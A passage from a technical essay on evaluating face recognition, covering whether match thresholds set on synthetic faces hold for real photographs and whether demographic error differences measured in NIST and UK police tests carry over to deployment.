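That would give 10,000 genuine pairs. At an FNMR of 1%, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 1% from 1.5%. Comparing every selfie with everyone else's document would give about 100 million impostor comparisons, enough to estimate an FMR of 1 in 10,000 with some confidence, even though each person appears in many of them.

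The researchers would then need about a dozen algorithms that a bank might buy. All of them should be good, because bad ones can be rejected without a benchmark, and none should have been trained on the test faces. Before looking at the customers' results, the researchers would run every algorithm on a synthetic dataset and on an archive of real photographs, and record the ranking and FNMRs that each dataset predicted. They would have to include the archive because the bank would otherwise use it.

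Two measures would be more useful to the bank than a correlation. The first is how many more customers it would reject by choosing the algorithm that ranked first on synthetic faces instead of the one that turned out best. In the 2021 expression test, the difference was 16 in every 100 genuine pairs. The second is how far the predicted FNMRs were from the actual ones, compared with a margin fixed in advance. If the synthetic set did as well as the archive on both measures, and did so again with customers in another country who use other phones, a bank would have good reason to test on synthetic faces instead of real ones.

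## Whether a threshold set on one set of faces holds for another

After choosing an algorithm, a bank or border agency still has to pick a threshold, and the right value depends on whose faces the system compares and how they were photographed. An organization with no pictures of its future users may want to set the threshold on synthetic faces and keep it for real ones. That works only if pairs of different synthetic people reach the same high similarity scores as pairs of different real people, and in the main experiment on this question they did not.

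### Why the highest scores decide

Let α be the permitted false match rate (FMR). The threshold is the lowest value T for which

(impostor pairs scoring T or more) / (all impostor pairs) ≤ α.

Since only the impostor tail affects T, the average impostor score reveals little about where T should be.

Suppose the impostor scores in two datasets follow bell curves with the same average, 0.10. The standard deviation is 0.10 in dataset A and 0.12 in dataset B.

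| Permitted FMR | Threshold from A | Threshold from B | FMR on B with A's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.333 | 0.379 | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.409 | 0.471 | 0.50% |
| 0.001% | 0.526 | 0.612 | 0.019% |

At a permitted false match rate of 1%, a threshold set on dataset A gives 2.6 times as many false matches as intended when used on dataset B. At 0.001%, it gives 19 times as many, although the difference between the two datasets hasn't changed.

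A few lookalikes can shift the threshold more than a wider spread of scores can. If one impostor pair in 500 in dataset A showed nearly identical faces and scored about 0.8, the average score would rise only from 0.100 to 0.101. But the threshold for an FMR of 0.1% would rise from 0.41 to about 0.8, because at any threshold well below that, the lookalikes alone would produce too many false matches.

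Labelling mistakes have the same effect. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's tests, Grother (2026) attributes high impostor scores in a gallery of 12 million police portraits to twins, siblings and people enrolled under two names. An FMR of 0.001% allows ten false matches in a calibration set of a million impostor pairs, so ten mislabelled pairs, each showing a single person, would account for all of them.

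Common summaries of accuracy hide this part of the distribution. The area under the ROC curve, for example, averages the share of genuine pairs accepted over every FMR from 0 to 100%, and 99.9% of that range lies above 0.1%. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026) compared the recognisers FaceNet and ArcFace on two million impostor pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. FaceNet had the larger area under the curve, but ArcFace accepted more genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1%.

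### The accuracy targets for Europe's borders

The EU's Entry/Exit System stores the faces of short-stay travellers from outside the EU. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets its accuracy targets. When the system checks a face against one stored reference, its false non-match rate (FNMR), the share of genuine matches it rejects, must be below 1% at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.05%, which means wrongly accepting five strangers in 10,000.

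These targets apply to the central matching service, which eu-LISA runs. Before enrolling a traveller, a border post must also compare the person's face with the photograph in the travel document, and each country sets up that check itself. Apila (2026), in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, points out that the rules do not explain how a country should choose the threshold for this check. An older guideline for automatic gates recommended an FNMR below 5% at an FMR of 0.1%, but Apila considers that guideline out of date. Travellers' pictures are hard to obtain for legal and practical reasons, so Apila tested whether synthetic faces could replace them for setting the threshold.

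### Apila's experiment

Apila used EdgeFace-S, a recogniser small enough for a portable device. It has 3.65 million adjustable parameters, while a large ArcFace model has about 65 million. But EdgeFace-S gets 99.80% of the pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild right, and the ArcFace model gets 99.83%.

The thresholds came from two synthetic datasets. FLUXSyn-ID contains 14,889 invented people, each with a passport-style portrait and several pictures meant to look like live captures. Apila used the portrait and two live pictures of each person. The other dataset, a version of Syn-Multi-PIE, contains 10,000 people, each with one neutral picture, one in different light and one with the head turned. Apila scored 100 million random impostor pairs from each dataset and set thresholds for five false match rates from 0.1% to 0.001%. Even at the strictest rate, about 1,000 pairs in each dataset scored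 above the threshold. A third calibration set combined the two datasets.

| Calibration set | FMR 0.1% | FMR 0.05% | FMR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.492 | 0.518 | 0.570 |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.640 | 0.663 | 0.708 |
| Both combined | 0.567 | 0.597 | 0.656 |

Each column uses the same software and the same permitted false match rate (FMR), so the differences within a column come from the faces. Syn-Multi-PIE's threshold for an FMR of 0.1% is higher than FLUXSyn-ID's threshold of 0.630 for an FMR of 0.001%.

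Apila then applied the thresholds unchanged to real photographs. Color FERET supplied frontal portraits of 994 people, taken in controlled conditions much like those for passport photographs. CFPW supplied frontal pictures of 500 celebrities with varied lighting and expressions. The next table gives the FNMRs.

| Intended FMR | FERET, FLUXSyn-ID threshold | FERET, Syn-Multi-PIE threshold | CFPW, combined threshold | CFPW, Syn-Multi-PIE threshold |
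|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.3% | 14.2% | 28.5% |
| 0.05% | 0% | 0.7% | 19.1% | 34.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 2.0% | 32.8% | 48.8% |
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 38.9% | 55.2% |
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 53.0% | 67.6% |

On FERET, the choice of synthetic dataset made a large difference at the strictest setting. The threshold set on FLUXSyn-ID rejected eight of 3,652 genuine pairs, while the one set on Syn-Multi-PIE rejected 217. At the Entry/Exit System's false match rate of 0.05%, both datasets would have given thresholds that met the 1% target for rejected genuine pairs.

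No Syn-Multi-PIE threshold was usable on the CFPW celebrity pictures. FLUXSyn-ID's thresholds are lower, so they reject fewer genuine pairs, but they still reject many at strict settings. For a given recogniser and set of genuine pairs, the FNMR depends only on the threshold, so nearby thresholds should give similar rates. FLUXSyn-ID's threshold for an FMR of 0.01% is almost the same as the combined threshold of 0.567, which rejected 14% of the CFPW pairs. Its strictest threshold, 0.630, is just below the 0.640 that rejected 28%.

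Apila does not give the FNMR for a threshold set on CFPW itself, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a badly chosen threshold from that of difficult pictures. The threshold is probably the larger cause, because with a suitable threshold the same software gets nearly all pairs right in Labeled Faces in the Wild, which also consists of varied web photographs.

### Too strict for real faces

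The FMRs show which way the thresholds were wrong. This table follows two of them across all four datasets.

| Faces | FMR at a threshold of 0.492 | FMR at a threshold of 0.640 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.1% (as intended) | 0.0006% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 2.4% | 0.1% (as intended) |
| Color FERET | 0.0007% | 0.0002% |
| CFPW | 0.0005% | below 0.0002% |

On real faces, the threshold of 0.492 produced about 140 to 200 times fewer false matches than Apila had targeted. A border agency might welcome the extra security. The threshold also rejected no genuine pairs in FERET, because they score 0.876 on average, far above any of the thresholds. Apila concludes that FLUXSyn-ID thresholds carry over reasonably well to controlled photographs, which is true of the rejections but not of the FMR.

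In CFPW, genuine pairs score only 0.692 on average, so an overly strict threshold rejects many legitimate users. Impostor scores average 0.015 in both real datasets, and the FMRs at a threshold of 0.492 are nearly equal, so the difference in rejections comes from the genuine pairs. A threshold this strict rejects legitimate users with poor pictures in order to provide more security than the agency asked for.

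A threshold can also prove too lenient when moved from one synthetic dataset to the other. One set to let through 0.1% of impostor pairs in FLUXSyn-ID let through 2.4% in Syn-Multi-PIE, 24 times as many. At an intended FMR of 0.001%, the actual rate was 0.132%, 132 times as high. Someone with only synthetic faces cannot tell whether the threshold will be too strict or too lenient for real users. Real pictures can also make a threshold too lenient. Grother showed that comparing very small images can give strangers high scores, and that turning the head raises both the FMR and the FNMR at a fixed threshold.

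Apila also tested photographs that blend two people's faces. More of them passed at lower thresholds, so lowering the threshold to reject fewer genuine travellers makes this kind of fraud easier.

A similar problem occurs outside ordinary face matching, in a related check on faces in video. *Doctor Trigger* (2026) set thresholds on one video collection and applied them to others. In one of these, a threshold meant to reject 1% of harmless faces rejected 9.7%, and one meant to reject 0.1% rejected 6.4%. Thresholds set on that collection and applied to the first rejected no harmless faces.

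### Why invented strangers score so high

In Apila's data, the recogniser gave pairs of different synthetic people higher similarity scores, on average, than pairs of different real people. The average impostor score was 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID and 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE, against 0.015 in both real datasets.

For Syn-Multi-PIE, part of the reason may be that the filter for near-duplicates runs before the edits to light, pose and expression. Colbois and colleagues suspected that the edits bring some faces close together again. They could have required a larger distance between faces at the start, but the generator would have discarded so many candidates that building a large dataset would have been very slow.

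Adding better synthetic faces does not remove the problem. If Apila drew the pairs for the combined set at random from all 24,889 people, about 16% of the pairs contained two Syn-Multi-PIE faces. Based on the separate datasets' false match rates, those pairs would have produced about 96% of the false matches at the combined threshold of 0.567. The dataset with more lookalikes therefore largely determines the threshold for both.

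FLUXSynID also had many lookalikes. Ismayilov, Sero and Spreeuwers (2025), who introduced the dataset in *FLUXSynID*, found them using thresholds set on 340,000 real impostor pairs. They then removed synthetic identities one at a time, starting with those involved in the most false matches, until the false match rate (FMR) within the dataset fell to the intended level.

| Recogniser | Intended FMR | Threshold from real faces | People left |
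|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.1% | 0.423 | 44.6% |
| ArcFace | 0.01% | 0.497 | 62.9% |
| AdaFace | 0.1% | 0.253 | 16.0% |
| AdaFace | 0.01% | 0.334 | 40.8% |

With AdaFace and a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, five in six of the synthetic identities had to be removed. Apila used all 14,889, which helps explain why the thresholds were too high for real faces.

A filtered version would probably give better thresholds, partly because the filter already relies on a threshold from real photographs. It removes faces until that threshold yields the intended FMR, so with the same recogniser the synthetic set will produce roughly the same threshold. A tester who has the real photographs could use them directly. With a different recogniser the result is uncertain, since filtering with ArcFace and with AdaFace removed very different numbers of faces. The filter also removed women and younger people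 more often than others, so the remaining faces no longer had the mix of people that Ismayilov and colleagues had specified.

The two recognisers also need different thresholds to reach the same false match rate (FMR) on the same real faces. Razeghi (2026) states formally in *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* that an FMR determines a threshold only for a given recogniser and calibration set. He therefore calibrated each of three recognisers separately, using synthetic identities that he excluded from the later evaluation.

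### How much could be chance

A threshold also varies with the people who happen to be in the calibration set. *Identities, Not Pairs* gives a formula for the effect. For *m* people with one picture each, the relative standard error of the measured FMR is

√[ 4(m − 2)κ / (m(m − 1)) + 2(1 − α) / (m(m − 1)α) ].

If all the pairs were independent, only the second term would apply. The first term accounts for people who resemble many others. Its κ is the variance of people's individual false match rates divided by the square of the average rate, so κ is zero if everyone is equally easy to confuse with a stranger.

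In tests on pictures of birds, cars, products and other objects, κ ranged from 4.9 to 76 at an FMR of 0.01%. With 1,000 identities, the standard error would be 14% of the FMR if pairs were independent, but these values of κ raise it to between 20% and 57%. The values may not hold for faces.

Apila's calibration sets were large enough to keep this error small. With 14,889 people and a κ of 76, the standard error at an FMR of 0.01% would be about 14%. At that setting, the FLUXSyn-ID threshold gave an FMR about 33 times too low on FERET and 57 times too high on Syn-Multi-PIE. Adding more synthetic people from the same generator would not have closed gaps that large.

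Chance affects a threshold more when the calibration set is small. In *Identities, Not Pairs*, the usual threshold sometimes gave 2.87 times the permitted false match rate even when the calibration and test objects came from the same collection, and the excess reached 3.37 times the permitted rate when they came from different product categories. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) reports that thresholds set on one group of faces missed their targets on new people. However, its test with masked faces had only 47 genuine pairs from nine people, so one more accepted pair would change the acceptance rate by two percentage points.

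### What Apila's experiment leaves open

Apila's results come from a single small recogniser. A larger one might separate the invented strangers better, so that its thresholds carry over with less error, or it might pick up similarities that the generator introduces. It would take little effort to repeat the experiment with the two dozen public models that Borsukiewicz and colleagues used to compare rankings.

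The pictures were not taken at a border either. Apila expects border pictures to fall between FERET and CFPW, since officers and kiosks control the pose and light to some extent. That is plausible, but the range is too wide to be much of a prediction. With the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold for an FMR of 0.05%, the FNMR was 0.7% on FERET and 34.5% on CFPW. Neither dataset includes comparisons between a live face and a document photograph that may be nearly ten years old.

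Apila also paired impostors at random. A person using someone else's passport would choose one with a similar face, and even strangers of the same age, sex and origin score higher than random pairs. The FMRs of 0.0007% and 0.0005% on real faces therefore underestimate the risk at a border. With more realistic impostors, the threshold would look less overly strict, but how much less is unknown.

### Where synthetic faces can help

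Apila still recommends using synthetic faces to develop a system and choose a first threshold, followed by a check on real pictures from the intended use. That check agrees with eu-LISA's preference for operational data when measuring accuracy. A new border system needs a threshold before its first traveller arrives, and engineers need faces to test whether the software computes scores, stores templates and applies the threshold correctly. For controlled portraits, FLUXSyn-ID gave a starting threshold that rejected almost nobody.

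The two synthetic datasets give different thresholds for the same FMR, but the increase needed to cut the FMR from 0.1% to 0.01% is fairly similar: 0.078 in FLUXSyn-ID and 0.068 in Syn-Multi-PIE. A tester might hope to measure the threshold at one FMR on a small set of real faces, then use synthetic faces to estimate how much to raise it for a lower FMR. Apila suggests combining real and synthetic data but does not test a method.

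The FERET results count against this shortcut. Raising the threshold by the same 0.078, from 0.492 to 0.570, reduced the FMR only from 0.0007% to 0.0003%, or from about 26 impostor pairs to 11. The few pairs that remain may be relatives or labelling mistakes, which a higher threshold does little to remove. Whatever they are, the highest impostor scores were distributed differently for the real faces than for the synthetic ones.

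### Real pictures for the final threshold

Images from a fairly small number of real users can be enough to correct a large error in the threshold. Suppose that 1,000 travellers let a border agency use their document photographs and kiosk pictures. Comparing each kiosk picture with everyone else's document photograph gives 999,000 impostor pairs. At an FMR of 0.05%, about 500 of these pairs should reach the threshold. Even if the measured FMR were uncertain by half because each person appears in many pairs, the agency would easily notice that the threshold it had set on synthetic faces gave an FMR that was wrong by a factor of 100.

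Estimating the false non-match rate (FNMR) requires more people, because each traveller supplies only one genuine pair. If the system rejects 10 of 1,000 travellers, the 95% interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%, which does not show whether the system meets the 1% target. If it rejects 10 of 2,000, the interval is about 0.3% to 0.9%, entirely below the target.

These travellers should not be the people the agency used to set the threshold. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) follows a sound procedure, although its subject is how much identity information general image software retains. The researchers set each threshold on one group of people, kept it fixed for tests on others, and reported the FMR they actually obtained and the number of false matches. Their minimum of 10,000 impostor pairs for an FMR of 0.01% is too low for a border, because the threshold then depends on about one pair, but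 readers can at least see this from the reported count. Under ISO/IEC's standard, researchers should also report an uncertainty interval for each error rate, which, as Ahmed and Imtiaz note, published studies often omit.

The agency also has to repeat the check when it changes the cameras or software, or when different travellers start to arrive. The Commission's decision requires a similar check of the central system, in which eu-LISA measures accuracy at least once a month on a representative sample of the pictures that each country captures at its borders. The system compares a traveller's face with the faces of other people chosen at random from its files and counts every match as false. It then deletes the templates used for the measurement, and no official needs to see any personal data.

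For the FNMR, the system counts how often a traveller's face failed to match their own record although other evidence had confirmed their identity. The decision calls the genuine comparisons "assumed" because some of the travellers may be impostors. A country could monitor its local document check in the same way, but it would have to add comparisons between people who look similar, since randomly chosen strangers are easier to tell apart than a traveller and the owner of a well-chosen stolen passport.

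## Whether measured differences between demographic groups carry over

A threshold that gives the intended false match rate (FMR) across a whole population can give a much higher rate for some groups within it. It can also reject a larger share of legitimate users in some groups than in others. Testers usually measure these differences on archived images, so a bank or police force has to judge whether they will also occur among its own users.

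Whether measured differences carry over probably depends on the kind of error. NIST's current results page, *FRTE Demographics*, explains that false matches happen mainly because two faces are anatomically alike, and occur even in pristine pictures. They are more common in a group if the algorithm gives strangers from that group higher similarity scores, which can happen when developers train it on too few such faces. False non-matches depend heavily on the picture. Underexposure affects dark-skinned people most, overexposure affects fair-skinned people most, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height photographs very tall and very short people at an angle.

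If this is right, differences between groups in the false match rate (FMR) come largely from the algorithm and should persist from tests on archived photos to use in airports, as long as the threshold and the mix of people are similar. Differences in the false non-match rate (FNMR) would come largely from the camera and the room, so a test done elsewhere would predict them poorly.

### NIST's study of 2019

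*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and border pictures. Only the mugshots had a record of race. For the other images, the team used country of birth as a rough substitute for race and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

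For many algorithms, false match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the application portraits, false match rates were highest for people from East Asia, West Africa and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times higher for women than for men, and higher for children and old people than for the middle-aged. But some algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces.

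Algorithms have improved a great deal since 2019, so these figures are out of date. But the study used several kinds of picture, so it is still useful for checking whether the two kinds of difference carry over. The differences in false matches by sex and age went in the same direction in every set of pictures, although their size varied. The differences in false non-matches changed direction between sets. Black people had the lowest false non-match rate on mugshots, but on border pictures the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

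Grother and colleagues attribute the reversal to image quality, since police photographers use a standard setup designed to work for all races and border officers do not. But the comparison does not isolate image quality, because the police photos are of African Americans and the border photos are of African-born travellers. The time between a person's two mugshots may also have differed between groups, which the team had not yet checked.

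Critics said that results from NIST's tests on standard portraits do not carry over to everyday situations. Grother and colleagues answered that demographic groups differ in false matches even when the portraits are good. That is a fair answer for false matches, but for false non-matches they had only one set of poorer pictures, and they used no web images or surveillance video.

### One threshold for everybody

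Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone because they cannot adjust it for each face. Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies ignore this and compare groups at the same false match rate, which requires a separate threshold for each group.

Adjusting the threshold for one group can give a misleading comparison, as an invented example shows. At the system's threshold, group A has a false match rate (FMR) of 0.001% and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 2%, while group B has an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 1%. A researcher raises the threshold for group B until its FMR is also 0.001%, which increases its FNMR to 4%, and reports that the system wrongly rejects members of group B twice as often as members of group A. In use, the system wrongly rejects members of group B half as often, but it is 100 times as likely to accept an impostor from their own group.

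NIST's current tables, last updated in March 2025, use one threshold per algorithm. For false matches, NIST sets the threshold to give an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.003%. It then compares high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The table shows the lowest and highest FMR across the 50 groups formed by two sexes, five age groups and five regions, with several summary measures of the spread. To compare women with men, NIST divides the women's FMR by the men's in each of the 25 combinations of age and region, then takes the geometric mean of the 25 ratios. Differences in age or region of birth between the women and men in the archive therefore cannot distort the result.

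NIST measures false non-matches by comparing border pictures with good portraits at a threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.001%, and reports the results by region of birth. In September 2026, Singal described the demographic disparities in NIST's latest one-to-one results as persistent.

Only a very large archive has enough image pairs to measure error rates in so many groups. A group with 100,000 pairs of images of different people would produce only three false matches at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.003%, too few to tell whether its true rate was average or double the average. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex on age, reports 195 billion comparisons, made by matching each of 442,019 portraits against each of 441,517 others.

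### Why random impostors understate false matches

A tester who pairs impostors at random mostly compares people who look nothing alike. Grother and colleagues cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security in which pairing impostors of the same age, sex and race produced a false match rate (FMR) about 100 times higher than pairing them at random.

Simple arithmetic makes that figure plausible. If a population divides evenly into two sexes, five age groups and five regions of origin, one random pair in 50 matches on all three. If nearly all false matches come from those pairs, their FMR is about 50 times the average. A threshold that accepts one random impostor in 100,000 would then accept about one in 2,000 impostors of the account holder's sex, age group and region.

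Random pairing can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose 90% of the people in a test belong to group A and 10% to group B. The FMR is 0.01% between two members of A and 0.1% between two members of B, and a member of A never matches a member of B. When impostors are chosen at random, the FMR is 0.009% for members of A and 0.01% for members of B, so the groups look almost equal. In a district where B makes up 90% of the population and A the rest, the same software would have an FMR of 0.09% for members of B and 0.001% for members of A, a ratio of 90.

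In a search, the make-up of the gallery has the same effect. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a one-to-many test with a gallery of about 350,000 people, including 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. One algorithm produced false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women as for Eastern European women. The algorithm's apparent greater difficulty with East Asian faces than with West African ones may partly reflect the larger number of East Asian women in the gallery.

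If most false alarms are matches within a group, dividing by group size roughly shows how easily the algorithm confuses two individuals. The ratio then falls from 200 to about 60 for East Asian women and rises from 19 to about 50 for West African women. Most of the apparent contrast between the two groups therefore came from their different sizes in the gallery. NIST warns that the table does not give insight that generalizes to other galleries, and that some algorithms do not search by making separate one-to-one comparisons. This calculation fails for those algorithms.

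The false match rates (FMRs) for demographically matched pairs are the figures most likely to carry over, because a system's owner can combine them with the demographic make-up of its own gallery. An average over random pairs from someone else's archive mixes these rates with that archive's make-up.

### The British police tests

In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory has tested several police algorithms on the 401 volunteers Mansfield recruited in 2022. One was Cognitec's software, which police use to search the Police National Database for unknown suspects. According to the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the test used police-style portraits, phone pictures, camera snapshots and selfies. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men.

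The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not. Without a threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the searches for people in the gallery. The next table shows the results with a threshold, where a false alarm is a search for someone not in the gallery that still returns a candidate.

| Threshold | People found | False alarms: White | Asian | Black | Black women |
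|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

With the same software and the same pictures, the measured difference in false alarms between Black and White people depends heavily on the match threshold. At a threshold of 0.90, there is no difference. At 0.80, the false-alarm rate for Black people is about 140 times the rate for White people, though the White rate probably comes from a single search. At 0.70, the ratio is only about four, but the gap has grown to 39 percentage points.

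When the threshold is raised to 0.90, results still differ between groups, but in another way. The software finds 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people.

False alarms in these searches mainly harm people in the database, whom the police may then treat as suspects. The laboratory therefore counted how often each group appeared as the top false candidate. It weighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, where Black women account for about 1% of arrests among the six groups and White men 69%. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the false top candidates and White men 29%. Unlike the test database, the real one does not hold equal numbers of each group, so its percentages will differ.

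The Home Office's *Summary* of the Cognitec test said that the department had bought a new algorithm and that police had reissued guidance on manual checks. The tested version dated from 2020, and Cognitec had since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The results still applied to the version that police were using.

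Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had known of the bias for over a year and had argued against a measure to address it because it produced fewer potential suspects. Raising the threshold has that effect. In the laboratory's test, raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 removed all the false alarms, but the software missed 8.1% of the people it should have found, up from 1.0%.

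### The same volunteers, three algorithms

The new algorithm comes from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) found no errors for any group at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981, so the laboratory had to choose thresholds outside that range to see any differences between groups. The laboratory also reported group results for Corsight's software on street video. The table compares false alarms at thresholds where all three algorithms produced them.

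| Group | Cognitec at 0.80 | Corsight at 40 | Idemia at 2,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

Black women have the highest false match rate in every column, both in still photographs and in street video. This fits the idea that group differences in false matches carry over from one kind of picture to another, but the size of the difference depends on the algorithm. With Cognitec, the rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for White women. With Idemia, it is about three times as high, which could be due to chance. The three tests are also not fully independent. They used the same 60 Black women and the same custody photographs, so a few volunteers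 with lookalikes in the gallery could have raised the rate in all three.

Demographic differences in how often people are missed do not carry over from one algorithm to another, even on the same still photographs. At high thresholds, Cognitec found 90% of Black women and 83% of Black men, while Idemia found 90% of Black women and 95% of Black men. On the street video, Corsight found Black men more often than any other group, but this was partly because more Black volunteers came on 28 July, the day with the best results overall, than on other days.

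### When a test finds no difference

The National Physical Laboratory calls an algorithm equitable at a given setting if testers find no difference between groups, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if it would not matter in practice. The second condition is easy to meet with a small test. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, the laboratory recorded a false-alarm rate of 0.83% for Black women and zero for White people on the full watchlist of 180,000. Only three volunteers caused any false alarms, so the difference was not significant and the test could not show whether the groups differ at that threshold. At 50 and below, where there were more false alarms, the difference was significant.

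The third condition depends on the size of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expected false alarms for 0.27% of Black women. It called the system inequitable because this exceeds the 0.1% limit that police guidance suggests. With a watchlist of 1,800, it expected false alarms for 0.027% and called the system equitable. The relative difference between the groups is the same in both cases, but the smaller watchlist leads to false alarms for fewer people.

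Despite Idemia's perfect test result, its software could still perform differently across demographic groups in use. It produced no false alarms in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be almost 0.08%, even if the searches were independent. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million photographs, about 100 times as many as the test gallery. By the laboratory's scaling rule, the false-alarm rate in a search of that database could be as high as about 8%. To prevent this, police might need to set the threshold above 3,981, where the software starts to miss people, and it misses more in some groups than in others.

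The test pictures were also sharp, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart, while suspects' pictures often come from security cameras. The laboratory says that scores change with image quality and that operators may need to adjust the threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the settings will be based on the laboratory's evidence and other sources, and that the accuracy and fairness of the service will be monitored in use. Monitoring will be necessary because nobody has shown that the error-free range exists for pictures from security cameras.

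### Measuring group differences with synthetic faces

Photo archives can show that error rates differ between groups, but they are less suited to finding the cause, because the groups often also differ in age, camera or lighting. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) tried to solve this problem with an experiment on generated faces. People judged the attributes of each face and whether each pair showed the same person. The researchers compared these judgements with the distances that three publicly available academic models computed between the faces. All three were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces than on White ones.

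This matches the usual direction of the differences on real photographs. Human judges can also spot the generated lookalikes that an automatic test would count as the algorithm's false matches.

However, the judges are biased too, because people remember faces from their own ethnic group better than faces from other groups. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) cites a review of thirty years of research on this effect alongside the synthetic experiment. If most judges came from one group, their mistakes on other groups' faces could look like mistakes by the algorithm.

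The experiment is also too small to show the differences that NIST measures. Even if all 48,000 pairs had been impostors, an FMR of 0.003% would have produced only one or two false matches. Liang and colleagues could compare overall accuracy between groups, but not the highest impostor scores, where the largest differences occur.

Unless its makers deliberately control the demographic mix, a synthetic dataset also inherits the mix of the photographs used to train its generator. In *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2024), Huber, Luu and colleagues used automatic classifiers to estimate the sex, age and ethnicity of the faces in three synthetic training sets and in the two real datasets that had trained the generators. White people made up 80% of one real dataset and 80% of the synthetic set derived from it. They made up 67% of the other real dataset, and 70% and 71%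 of the two synthetic sets derived from it. But the share of people aged 60 or over fell from 4% in the real photographs to 0.6% and 0.2% in the synthetic ones. The age figures are rough, because the age classifier was right only about 60% of the time, but a test on such faces could provide almost no evidence about old people.

Huber and colleagues also checked whether all pictures of one person received the same ethnic label. In the real dataset, an average of 92% of a person's pictures had that person's most common label. In one synthetic set the average was only 73%, perhaps because its makers had blended identities without matching their ethnicity. A tester cannot measure a group's error rate if pictures of the same person are assigned to different groups.

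The same study used real photographs to test recognisers trained on synthetic faces. Like the model trained on real faces, they were most accurate on White people. Whether they were more biased depended on the measure. On one benchmark, the accuracy gap between the best and worst group was 8 percentage points for the model trained on real faces and 10 for one of those trained on synthetic faces. But the model trained on real faces made 2.1 times as many errors on the worst group as on the best, while the one trained on synthetic faces made only 1.3 times as many, because it made many errors on every group.

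Developers can generate the same number of faces for each group, as Korshunov and colleagues did, but the faces in some groups may still be less varied. When Ismayilov and colleagues filtered lookalikes out of their synthetic dataset, they removed more women and young people than others. A test on the unfiltered dataset would probably have found more false matches among women, as NIST does with real photographs, but part of the difference would have come from the generator.

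### People whom the tests leave out

NIST's 2019 study found higher false match rates in children, but its current one-to-many demographic test includes only adults. The youngest people in the age annex and the British tests were just over 12, and everyone under 18 in the British tests was a police cadet. A school can't use these results to estimate how often software would confuse two eight-year-olds.

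The comparisons also omit people who do not fit the testers' categories. The British volunteers included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, whom the laboratory left out of its ethnic comparisons. NIST chooses countries with little recent migration between continents so that birthplace can stand in for ethnicity. This makes its groups easier to interpret but leaves no group for someone such as a Londoner with one Nigerian and one Polish parent.

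Neither NIST's tables nor the laboratory's reports give separate results for people with facial differences, such as burns, large birthmarks, facial paralysis or a cleft lip. Software can fail often for such a group while the overall error rate barely changes. If one user in 500 has a condition that makes the software fail half the time, the overall FNMR rises by 0.1 percentage points. A test with 401 volunteers would include about one such person.

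Testers should deliberately recruit people with facial conditions or injuries, because waiting for a larger random sample to include enough of them would be slow. If the system accepted all of 300 volunteers with a particular condition, its true rejection rate for people with that condition would probably be below 1%. Synthetic faces are a poor substitute for these volunteers because current generators have particular trouble with injured faces. The test should also count attempts in which the software finds no face. NIST did not report these failures by group in 2019.

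### What would settle the matter

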